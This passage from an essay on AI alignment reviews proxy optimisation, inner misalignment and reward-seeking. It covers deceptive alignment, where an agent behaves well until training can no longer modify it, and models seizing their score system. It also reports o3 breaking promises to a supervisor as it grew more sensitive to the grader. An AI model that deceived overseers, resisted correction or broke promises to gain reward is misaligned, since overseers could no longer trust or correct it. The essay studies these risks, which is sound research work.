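Minimal Balance implies that optimising X never reaches the best outcome. In the example, the best outcome is 3.32 units of each attribute, for a V of 6.64, and optimising X leaves V 2.4 short of that. Actual Balance implies that we end up worse off than we began. If the world starts with two units of each attribute, optimising X raises V from 4 to 4.25, so Actual Balance fails. If it starts with three units of each, optimising X lowers V from 6 to 4.25, so Actual Balance holds.

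These conditions are easier to believe than compactness, and they don't require V to have a precise numerical scale. But Actual Balance comes close to restating the conclusion it is meant to support. We already know that the optimiser drives the missing attributes to their floors, and the condition adds that this would be worse than what we have now. How bad such a world would be is still a factual question. The claim about floors also assumes that cutting any attribute frees resources for the others. That is plausible for money or land, but less so for something like trust, which often makes other goods easier to produce. The model also describes only where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes.

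### When optimising a proxy is harmless

Sometimes even unlimited optimisation does no damage. Neth gives a case in which two attributes trade off one for one within a fixed total, and V gives the second twice the weight of the first. If X measures only the second attribute, every trade the optimiser makes raises V, so maximising X also maximises V.

More often, the optimisation has to stop somewhere. If the system in the happiness and beauty example starts with two units of happiness and four of beauty, which uses up the whole budget, V is 6. Trading beauty for happiness raises V until there are 3.32 units of each. After that, the same trade lowers V. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in X also improve V if X covers the attributes that people currently care about most, relative to the budget needed to increase them, and the optimiser wastes nothing.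 The designers can then choose a new X and repeat. Optimising X is also safe if the system leaves every attribute missing from X unchanged, though this is hard to ensure for attributes nobody can measure.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* contains a similar result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however little information the designers can supply, there is some X and some limited amount of optimisation that will do better than not using the system. The proof shows that the right amount exists, but not how to find it. Karwowski and colleagues do give a rule for when to stop optimising, and prove that it avoids the fall in true reward.

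Neth suggests, more informally, that we stop when things start getting worse. This requires much less than measuring V, but people still have to notice the decline in time. The harm may be delayed, or the decline may have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster. The system also has to let people switch it off.

### What a trained policy wants

These results all describe what happens to V when something raises X. They assume that something is given, and don't show what goal a trained policy would pursue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box that increases X. Skalse and colleagues compare policies by their scores, regardless of how the policies work internally. Karwowski and colleagues compute their policies directly from the reward, so the policies can't develop a different goal.

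So none of them covers the dust-scattering robot under the perfect inspector, where X already equals V. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* acknowledges a related gap. Developers often train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with frozen parameters. Such a system is not explicitly optimising any objective once deployed, and the paper leaves open when it would be safe.

If a policy plans towards some Y, the same mathematics applies with Y in place of X. A policy whose Y leaves out most of what people care about would have the same reason to sacrifice those things. But whether training produces such a policy, and with which Y, depends on how training works.

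## How can training on X produce a system that pursues Y?

Suppose the infallible inspector from the cleaning example scores the robot, so X is exactly what the designers want. Training can still produce the robot that scatters dust, because in the training rooms it behaves as well as any other robot.

### Many goals earn the same score

Write π_Y for the policy that pursues a goal Y as well as possible. A goal fits the training data if pursuing it earns the best available score on X in the training situations:

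$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[X(\pi_Y)] = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[X(\pi)]$$

X itself satisfies this equation, and so does every other goal that recommends equally good behaviour in those situations.

Hubinger and colleagues call this unidentifiability. Often the cause is a lack of variety, as in the training rooms with sealed bins. But the ambiguity can remain even when the data show what is being rewarded. In one of their examples, the reward is for light from a lamp, which turns on only ten seconds after a button is pressed. A policy that pursues button presses and a policy that pursues light will both press as often as they can. Someone reading the records could work out that the reward is for the light, because the reward always arrives ten seconds after the press. But training still doesn't favour either policy, because both get the same score.

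Many goals are compatible with doing well in training and only one of them is X, so Hubinger and colleagues infer that most planners that do well will have the wrong goal. This argument is weak if it rests on counting alone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the same objection applies to any machine learning system, since many functions fit its training data, yet trained systems often work well on inputs unlike those they trained on. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano similarly says that very few possible programs will do your taxes, yet people still find one. The outcome depends on how likely training is to find each goal, and that likelihood depends on more than the training score.

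### What breaks the tie

When policies score equally, training tends to favour those that are simpler to encode, quicker to run, or easier to reach by small changes. Hubinger and colleagues argue that all three tendencies can favour a policy that pursues a proxy over one that pursues X.

Speed matters because a policy that pursues X has to keep working out what leads to X. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. In effect, the search has done it in advance and stored the result as a goal. Even an imperfect proxy may be useful if it leaves more computation for planning.

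Simplicity has a similar effect. Pain and food are close to the senses, so a goal about them has a short description. Early humans could not observe DNA, so a goal about genes would have required an inborn model of it.

The third tendency comes from gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, which makes many small adjustments and keeps those that help the network as it currently is. The robot must predict how its movements affect dust before it can use a link between dust and a clean floor. It may therefore become good at pursuing dust before it learns the link, or without ever learning it.

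The argument from simplicity may not apply as well to present-day AI. Language models learn to predict huge amounts of human writing before anyone trains them as assistants, so they already have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness. Carlsmith notes that natural selection could not build on an existing concept of genetic fitness, because humans had none until recently. If a network already contains the concept that its designers want it to care about, a goal that uses the concept may be easy to add. But a system can understand honesty without caring about it.

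### Are minimal circuits free of daemons?

If penalties help determine which goal emerges, perhaps designers could choose one that excludes the dangerous goals. Christiano explored this idea in *Open question* (2018). Someone who searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past may find what he calls a daemon, a consequentialist that happens to be motivated to predict well, perhaps because it has realised that only good predictors survive. If conditions change, it may start making "predictions" that serve its own goals instead.

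Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. It sets no limit on how long a program runs, and a short program with unlimited time can do a lot of planning. He suspected that the problem would disappear if the search selected only for computational efficiency. To make this precise, he asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a daemon, since a circuit needs more gates to do more computation.

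Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit that predicts well can't be a daemon. A daemon has to answer "Should I predict well?" before it predicts, and a circuit that goes straight to predicting does the same job with fewer gates. This is hard to prove, because the daemon's reasoning might be as scrambled as an encrypted message, and then no efficient procedure could construct the smaller circuit from the daemon. Christiano thought the question had little importance in itself, because almost all realistic training favours simplicity as well as speed. But he hoped that answering it would produce ideas useful for harder versions of the question.

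The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that a shortage of computation can create daemons too. A brain that reasoned from "maximise genetic fitness" to every action would not have had enough computing power to choose well. Humans instead evolved goals such as eating tasty food and making friends, which led to reproduction in the environment where they evolved. The smallest circuit that could match humans at reproducing in some range of environments would have these subgoals built in, because that would save gates. It would keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer led to reproduction.

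Christiano agreed. His argument concerned reasoning that a circuit could leave out, but a person who eats because food tastes good isn't reasoning about whether to reproduce, so there is no such reasoning to leave out. He then distinguished upstream from downstream daemons and said that his argument plausibly covered only the downstream kind.

Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that even the smallest circuit that solves a set of problems may be deceptive, because the quickest way to solve some sets of problems is to learn. For example, the smallest circuit that can classify images according to many different sets of labelled examples may contain a learning algorithm. That algorithm would be efficient, but the models it learned might not be, and one of them might be deceptive. A commenter objected that a circuit with the right answers built in would be faster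 than one that had to learn them. Hubinger argues that with enough problems, storing all the answers takes more room than storing a learner. Another commenter noticed that the formal proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any property. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the inner learner would produce a deceptive model for at least one problem.

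### Upstream and downstream daemons

The two names refer to cause and effect in the training environment. An upstream daemon pursues something that causes X. A downstream daemon pursues something that X causes, so it brings about X as a means. With robots, the difference looks like this:

| | Upstream daemon | Downstream daemon |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | To sweep up as much dust as possible | To stay in service |
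| Why it scores well | Sweeping leaves the floor clean as a side effect | It knows that the designers scrap robots with low scores, so it cleans |
| When it stops cleaning | When it can sweep up more dust by making a mess | When a low score can no longer get it scrapped |
| What wider testing does | Exposes it, if a test room has a bin that opens | May expose nothing, because it cleans whenever it might be in a test |

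Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely but also much easier to deal with. The dust-sweeping robot isn't hiding anything. Before deployment, the designers need to find the situations that expose it, and they can keep retraining it so that it never moves far from situations it has trained on.

Training may have to rule out a great many wrong goals. If it takes *k* bits to describe X, there are about 2^k shorter descriptions, and Hubinger and colleagues say that distinguishing X from every simpler goal gets exponentially harder as X gets more complex. This may be too pessimistic, since one situation can rule out many goals at once. If each new training room eliminated half of the remaining goals, twenty rooms would narrow a million goals to about one, though the designers would still have to think of the right rooms.

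Wider testing may not catch a downstream daemon, because the system has a reason to look for the first opportunity to misbehave without anyone stopping it. Christiano noted that the crucial change between training and deployment may be that the system has become powerful enough to seize control, which designers can hardly avoid if they want powerful systems. A daemon could also wait for a signal that testers can't produce. Hubinger and colleagues suggest the factors of a particular enormous number, which the system could easily check. Nobody can compute them during training, but someone may later. Christiano accepted in the AI Impacts interview that cases like this are an obstacle, but still thought it plausible that testers could get round it, for instance by showing that a model's behaviour depends on a check of this kind without finding an input that passes it.

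### Proxy alignment and deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues make a very similar distinction within proxy alignment, in which a policy pursues a proxy for X. They call the upstream case side-effect alignment and the downstream case instrumental alignment. They also allow for mixtures, in which a third quantity raises both X and Y. Christiano likewise warned that his two kinds don't separate cleanly.

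Their example of instrumental alignment is a robot whose goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor. In deployment, it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. The robot is a downstream daemon because it cleans only as a means to its own goal. It isn't an adversary, because it has no knowledge of training, and a potted plant in the training room would have exposed it. A policy is an adversary to wider testing only if it produces X because of what training would otherwise do to it.

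Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and illustrate it with an agent on a small grid. Training rewards the agent for going to corner A, but the agent wants to visit corner B in as many rounds as possible. There are five rounds, and training can modify the agent only after rounds one and two. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal to A, and it has visited B once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and can visit B in the remaining three. An agent that knows the rules will therefore go to A until training ends. If it can't tell which round it is in, its best plan is to go to B with a probability somewhat above one half.

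For this to happen, the agent must meet three conditions:

1. It cares about what happens after training has modified it.
2. It understands that training selects it for X, and has some idea of what X is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end.

A robot that cares only about the dust it sweeps up during the current shift fails the first condition. It has no reason to give up dust today to protect its goal tomorrow, so it scatters dust as soon as it can. Hubinger and colleagues don't know what would cause training to produce a longer-term goal, but they think the most likely cause is a training setup that rewards planning across episodes.

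A policy can also score well because it is mistaken. Suppose a robot's goal is for as little matter as possible to exist, and it wrongly believes that it destroys the dirt it removes. It will clean well until it learns that the dirt still exists. Adding more rooms would not reveal its goal unless the robot learned this in one of them.

### How an upstream daemon could become a downstream one

According to Christiano, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. He thought that without this change, it would be hard to be so pessimistic about testing in a wider range of cases. Wei Dai offered another reason for pessimism. The developers might find that their system fails the wider tests and not know what to do next, and a less careful project might overtake them.

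With the cleaning robot, the change could go like this:

1. Training finds a policy that wants to sweep up dust, which scores well in the first rooms.
2. The designers add bins that open, and the robot loses points by scattering dust.
3. Further training improves the robot's understanding of the world, including the inspector and the way low scores lead to modification.
4. The robot cleans properly so that training won't change its goal, and waits until it can safely scatter dust.

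The robot pursues dust throughout. At first, this happens to produce a clean floor, but by the end the robot cleans the floor so that it can keep pursuing dust.

The lost points in the second step could instead have given the robot the right goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a race between training adjusting the policy's goal towards X and the policy learning about X while keeping its old goal. If the policy learns fast enough, it behaves perfectly for strategic reasons. Its goal then has little effect on its score, so training is unlikely to change that goal. Wider training therefore removes crude upstream daemons but also creates the conditions in which a more capable one would benefit from deception.

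A deceptive policy uses computation to watch for chances to misbehave, so training that favours speed works against it, in line with Christiano's intuition about minimal circuits. But training that favours simplicity may help it, because it can work out what X is from its surroundings instead of storing a full description. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative, and it doesn't show which effect is larger.

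### What evolution shows

Natural selection is the standard example of training on X producing a system that pursues Y. It selected organisms for genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes in later generations. Many organisms, such as plants, respond to their surroundings without planning. Humans plan, but mostly for the kind of subgoals Wei Dai described. Contraception lets people pursue many of these subgoals without having children, and people who do so are using abilities that natural selection gave them in ways that lower their fitness.

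Yudkowsky draws two lessons from this. The first is that optimising hard for an exact and simple X doesn't produce a mind that pursues X. He says this happened "in the only case we know about" and expects it to happen again. The second is that abilities carry over to new situations better than goals do. Human intelligence eventually allowed people to land on the Moon, while the link between what people want and what spreads their genes weakened.

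The example shows that the second problem can occur even when X is perfectly clear. Hubinger and colleagues claim little more than this, calling it an evocative analogy and to some extent an existence proof. It illustrates only upstream daemons, since people don't eat or make friends to stop natural selection from modifying them.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, denies that evolution is the only known case. Each person's brain has circuits that produce rewards, and each person acquires values by learning under those rewards. This has happened billions of times, with small variations. He considers it much better evidence about AI than evolution is, because a brain and a neural network both learn through many small updates, with a mixture of reward and prediction. Natural selection works on genes, which shape the brain only indirectly. He argues that in almost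 every way a brain differs from an AI system, evolution differs more.

The second problem remains in Turner's comparison, because he thinks human values are themselves inner alignment failures with respect to the brain's reward system. But the comparison changes the evidence about how bad the results tend to be, since it isn't obviously disastrous that people end up valuing their families more than their own reward signals. Turner also rejects the idea that a reward should represent the designers' goal, and compares it to a chisel that shapes how the system thinks. On that view, designers should ask which values a given reward produces, and a mismatch between X and Y isn't a failure in itself.

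Christiano took his breeding comparison further in 2019. He told AI Impacts that trying to breed an animal modestly smarter than humans and "really docile and friendly" seemed like it might work. He described MIRI's position as the view that such an animal wouldn't stay friendly if its intelligence or situation changed radically. Christiano didn't see why it needed to stay friendly through such changes, since it could help to breed a slightly smarter animal that was also friendly, and each generation would have more intelligence to use in keeping the next one friendly.

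The breeding example shows that selection can produce a chosen disposition. It is less convincing about deception, because the animals people have bred so far didn't understand breeding. A breeder also selects on behaviour, and an animal smarter than the breeder might work out that docile animals get to have offspring. Christiano's plan depends on the first generation being friendly enough to help, and on no later step being large enough to break the chain.

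### Does the trained system have to be a planner?

All of these daemons are consequentialists. A trained policy could instead be a bundle of heuristics, like the trash-grabbing reflex, and pursue no goal.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied environments favour planning. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which requires a different policy. They measure the effort of a search in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Training has P bits to spend. It uses f(x) of them to build a planner that can do *x* bits of its own searching in any situation, and divides the rest equally between ready-made responses to the N situations. The total effort that goes into each situation is

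$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

To see how this behaves, take P = 100 and f(x) = x², a cost chosen only for illustration:

| Kinds of situation, N | Best amount of planning, *x* | Bits per situation with that planner | Bits per situation with no planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

A planner barely helps with two situations, but with a hundred it does ten times as well as ready-made responses because it can direct all its effort at the current situation. Simplicity can also favour planning. A list of every turn in one long maze may be longer than a procedure for solving any maze, so training on a single maze could produce a general maze solver.

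There are also reasons to expect training to produce heuristics rather than a planner. Developers often use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours doing the work during training instead of planning at run time. Gradient descent may also be unable to reach a planner if a partly formed one doesn't improve performance. And the toy model shows only that planning is useful. A system can plan within each task without pursuing one goal across all of them.

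In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a related objection to the claim that training will inevitably lead AI to seek power. He says the claim depends on the mistaken assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says Anthropic's research finds them much more psychologically complex. Models acquire many humanlike motivations, or personas, while learning to predict human writing. Anthropic compares a model at this stage to an author who must understand the characters in a story. Amodei says later training mostly selects among these personas instead of giving the model an entirely new goal. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to derive every method from the desired result.

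This is evidence about current models, and critics reply that it won't hold for much more powerful ones. They argue that planning works so well that a system with it would beat one without it, and someone would build the stronger system. Their argument is about what developers will eventually want to build, so it can be right even if today's training produces no such systems. But it doesn't show that a system that plans well must have a single overriding goal.

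Amodei still thinks misalignment is a real risk. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, he writes, and some of those behaviours will be coherent, persistent and destructive. Models also become more coherent as they learn to complete longer tasks. A model might pick up the role of a rebellious AI from science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game and must defeat everyone else to win. It might also have a power-hungry personality without wanting power for anything in particular. In the video-game case, the model would have a Y in the full sense, even though the goal came from a persona and was one of many motives.

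Carlsmith offers another alternative to the single-minded planner: an AI with non-consequentialist motives, which concern the action itself rather than its results. Someone with a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if this means telling five lies later. An AI could follow instructions in the same way, by checking whether each action complies. It would accept an instruction to shut down even though it could not follow any instructions afterwards.

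Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will tend to maximise a consistent set of preferences, because otherwise others could exploit them. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay for each swap and end up with what it had at the start. Carlsmith answers that an agent with a rule against lying can have consistent preferences at every moment, even if it cares now about not lying now, and in an hour about not lying then. The relevant theorems don't involve time. Any remaining disadvantage may also be small, and he notes that charm and energy seem to do more for people's success than being impossible to exploit in this way.

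He takes more seriously the possibility that developers will build long-term planners on purpose, because customers will want AI that can, for example, make money over several years. A system that does this only because it was told to need not care about money for its own sake, but it still has to plan, and any rule against breaking the law will get in the way of the plan. If a rule forbids lying, a strong planner may find a way to mislead people that doesn't quite count as lying. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem.

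Carlsmith thinks rules can tolerate more error than goals can. Suppose training gives an AI a rule about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI may still reject every dishonest route to power it encounters, just as an image classifier can recognise most cats without having the exact human concept of a cat. An AI that tried to fill the world with schmonesty would be more dangerous, because it would search for the cases in which the two concepts differ. How much protection the rule gives therefore depends on how strongly the AI's other goals favour breaking it and how many routes to power the AI has.

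## Which problem is it when a system pursues reward itself?

The dust-scattering robot is easy to classify because its goal is clearly not X, but some goals are much closer to X. In his 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano described an AI that runs a warehouse and wants good logistics figures to reach the data centre. He contrasted it with a more speculative kind of AI that has arbitrary goals.

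An AI with arbitrary goals is an example of the second problem. It might send the data centre good figures for years only so that nobody replaces it. An AI that wants the figures themselves has a goal very close to X, and whether it counts as pursuing X depends on what X is.

### The task as measured, or the recorded signal

Suppose the designers want parcels delivered. Couriers scan each parcel at the customer's door, a program counts the scans, and a computer in the data centre stores the count. The training algorithm reads the stored count as the reward. The figures below are invented and cover one day.

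| What the AI does | Parcels delivered | Boxes scanned | Number stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends out the parcels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sends out empty boxes | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Overwrites the stored number | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

V is the number of parcels delivered. If X is the task as measured, meaning the number of boxes scanned, an AI that overwrites the stored number scores zero on X. It is pursuing something else, which is the second problem. If X is the recorded signal, meaning the stored number itself, the same AI is optimising X extremely well, and the problem is that X was badly chosen. An AI that sends out empty boxes exploits a badly chosen X under either definition.

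X is the score that training uses to select among policies. This favours identifying X with the stored number, since that is what the algorithm reads. But on this reading, any system that seizes the computer holding its score has achieved the training objective perfectly, and few people who say they trained an AI to do logistics mean that. If the AI couldn't reach the stored number during training, the last two columns always matched, so training gave it no reason to pursue one over the other.

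Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seekers as just one type in a larger family of AIs. One type in this family pursues high reward over the current training episode, and another pursues a high return on the single action it is taking. Neither would have much reason to care whether the data centre is still running next year, whereas an AI that pursued high reward indefinitely would.

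The classification also depends on what the AI does when scoring stops. Once the designers deploy the AI and stop training it, there may be no stored number to raise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the approval a reward-seeker was tracking is then undefined. The AI might stop trying, or it might try to get scores recorded anyway, for instance by taking control of the data centre. A discussion under *Physics of RL*, an essay that models how reward-seeking spreads, suggests the more benign possibility that the AI works out what a good grader would reward if there were one.

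Training can't have selected among these responses directly, because scoring was always on. An AI could therefore pursue exactly X throughout training and still have a goal that goes beyond X afterwards. If that goal leads it to seize the data centre, the failure looks more like the second problem.

### Does reward become the goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training usually won't produce systems that pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In the warehouse example, such an agent would rather overwrite the stored number than deliver parcels that nobody counts.

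Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. The simplest version relies on this equation:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,R \,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

R is the total reward for one attempt at a task, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy takes action a_t in situation s_t. The symbol ∇_θ gives the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. The right-hand side gives the size of each adjustment. Once something outside the network has scored an attempt, the algorithm works out which parameter changes would make the actions in that attempt more likely, and makes them in proportion to R. Designers usually subtract an average score from R first, so that worse-than-average attempts become less likely.

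Reward enters only as a multiplier, and the policy doesn't need to know that reward exists. Turner compares this to eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to eating the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. A robot that earns reward for putting trash away has mostly been "thinking" about trash. If it later learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no habit of acting for the sake of the button.

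Turner wrote that policy-gradient methods reinforce the computations that came before the reward. He later withdrew this as a general claim and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and so shapes the agent's thinking.

The equation shows that a policy can score well without pursuing reward, but not that the policy won't come to pursue it. The left-hand side is the slope of average reward, so each step tends to move the policy towards whatever scores higher, including acting for the sake of reward if that scores higher.

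Turner anticipated this objection and gave several answers. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a completed task. An agent that already cares about putting trash away could foresee that pressing the button would change its values and make it put away less trash, so it would not press it. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy assume far more exploration than any real agent does. If they applied to people, Turner writes, the brain's learning algorithm could force someone to cross the world to take cocaine.

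He did not rule out the opposite outcome. Some people care strongly about reward, and he expected intelligent agents to care about it as a secondary value. He also thought that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-based thinking, because every task could reinforce it, while skills specific to one task would be reinforced only by that task. He had not yet analysed systems that begin as pretrained language models. Most leading AI systems today start that way and then train on many kinds of task, so his strongest claims don't automatically apply to them.

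### Would a reward-seeker score higher?

Christiano replied in the comments that policies learned by reinforcement learning probably don't purely optimise anything. But he expected a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world to do better by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent would tend to select the reward-seeking policy over time. He gave little weight to the fact that people don't simply maximise their own reward, because he doubted that reward alone explains human desires such as the wish to avoid death or to see one's children succeed.

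The cleaning robot from earlier can show how strong this selection is. Covering the camera scores 10 and cleaning scores 9. If the robot covers the camera in a fraction *p* of its shifts, its average score is 9 + *p*. Write *z* for the log-odds of covering it, which is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The slope of the average score is

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{dz} = p\,(1-p)\,(10-9)$$

The slope is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5, about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01, and zero at *p* = 0. A behaviour that the robot never tries therefore gets no reinforcement, however much better it would score.

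The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training method that compares several attempts at the same task. The amount each batch reinforces a behaviour is proportional to how often the behaviour occurs, multiplied by its average advantage over the alternatives. The Beam developers found that combining these two quantities let them predict more accurately how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning. More generally, *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates.

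Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, focused his answer to Christiano on exploration. An agent that explored everything would eventually drop an anvil on its own head. Suppose that in its first few tasks, an agent gets reward if and only if it completes the task. It might come to care about completing tasks, reward, or both. If it comes to care about completing tasks and then learns how training works, it may deliberately avoid situations that would teach it to care about reward. Another commenter, Richard Ngo, added that agents may learn goals other than reward well before training converges, even if they don't steer their own exploration.

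Christiano thought this could work only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden's comment helps explain why they disagree. If the only way to get reward without doing the task is to seize the reward system, an agent could go through all of training without trying it. But an agent would find it hard to avoid exploiting small mismatches. When people rate answers, an AI can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like, and it would meet that opportunity every day. Byrnes accepted that this gives reward-seeking an edge if other things are equal, but other parts of the training algorithm, such as penalties that keep a network simple, could still favour a policy that scores slightly lower.

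Even where Christiano is right, his argument may not show that the policy will pursue reward itself. Suppose a programming task gives reward whenever a set of tests passes. A policy that tries to write good code will sometimes score lower than one that tries to pass the tests. But if reward always matches the test results during training, a policy that pursues passing tests scores the same as one that pursues reward.

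Part of the dispute is about words. A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* commented that a reward function can be an objective without encoding the trained model's goal. Turner preferred not to call it an objective, because the word encourages people to assume that the model shares it. We can avoid that assumption by distinguishing the algorithm's target from the policy's target. In the policy-gradient equation, average reward is the algorithm's target by construction. Whether it also becomes the policy's target is an empirical question, and the answer can vary between systems.

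The pursuit of reward can also vary within one system. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing language models in terms of cognitive patterns, computations that influence a model's actions and may be active only in some contexts. A model might reason about graders when it writes code but never in ordinary conversation.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

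Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, takes up Turner's remark about broad training more formally. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

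*Physics of RL* works through the idea in a toy model. In each environment, the policy reasons about reward in a fraction *p* of its attempts and otherwise relies on skills specific to that environment. Its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,S_{\text{seek}} + (1-p)\,S_{\text{local}}$$

where the two S terms are the average scores for each kind of attempt. While S_seek is larger, *p* tends to grow. But local skills also improve with practice, and if they catch up before *p* has grown much, reward-seeking stays rare.

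Training on more environments gives reward-seeking longer to spread, because each local skill improves much more slowly. Suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds of practice. In a single environment, the local skill gets up to 1,000 rounds, but across a hundred environments, each local skill gets only about ten. If reasoning about reward transfers perfectly between environments, what the policy learns about it in any round helps in all of them.

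The model also addresses Turner's point that an agent may rarely think about reward at first. *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can still win from a very low starting frequency if the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in that frequency multiplies the number of environments required by about the same factor.

These results depend on assumptions that the essay calls strong and unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that local skills don't help a reward-seeking attempt. But a reward-seeking policy still needs maze-solving skills if the grader rewards solving a maze. If local skills do help, reward-seeking could be easier to learn, because it would benefit as those skills improved. One commenter raised the opposite possibility, that reward-seeking may add nothing worth learning if it merely relies on skills the policy needs anyway.

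Another commenter pointed out that reward-seeking isn't the only thing that transfers well, since arithmetic does too. This matters for the dispute between Turner and Christiano because "work out what the user wants and do it" is also a general strategy, and varied training might favour both it and reward-seeking over a large collection of reflexes. To favour reward-seeking over helping the user, training also needs tasks in which the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, as in Finnveden's small mismatches. The models therefore make Christiano's prediction more plausible for today's varied training, but not inevitable. They also break the disagreement down into quantities that researchers can try to measure, such as how often reward-seeking occurs at the start, how much it raises the score, and how well it transfers.

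### What happened to o3

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reward-seeking grows during an actual training run. They used four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different stages of a run that trained its capabilities without any safety training. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that does what its developers want and one that does what the grader wants behave alike while the two agree, so the experiment made the model believe that they disagree:

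1. The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one set, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are swapped.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described what each party prefers, but not how AI models respond.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how far their style followed the grader's supposed preference.

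If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model that aimed to please users might have assumed that users shared it. Giving users the opposite preference rules out that explanation. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have recognised the test and chosen what it thought the evaluator wanted.

To check the method, the researchers trained versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers suspect this was partly because the original model already leaned that way.

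Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This increase was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, which suggests that training specifically increased sensitivity to the grader.

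The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set described the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
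|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The behaviour behind the 9% figure comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. In that condition, the late version believed that leadership wanted the task finished and the grader wanted honesty. It usually kept its promise, giving up the chance to complete the task in order to do what it thought would earn approval. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent in general. They found a similar pattern in a second test involving falsified reports.

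Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. If representing the grader helps a model score well, that supports the central step in Christiano's argument.

So the experiment counts against Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a secondary concern, at least for some models in some programming environments. It doesn't count against his claim that reward works by reinforcement and need not become the policy's goal, and the early version of o3 was much less sensitive to the grader despite having had some of the same training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement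 learning. The effect did not appear. This was a small project on one model, but the result fits the view that the outcome depends on the details of training.

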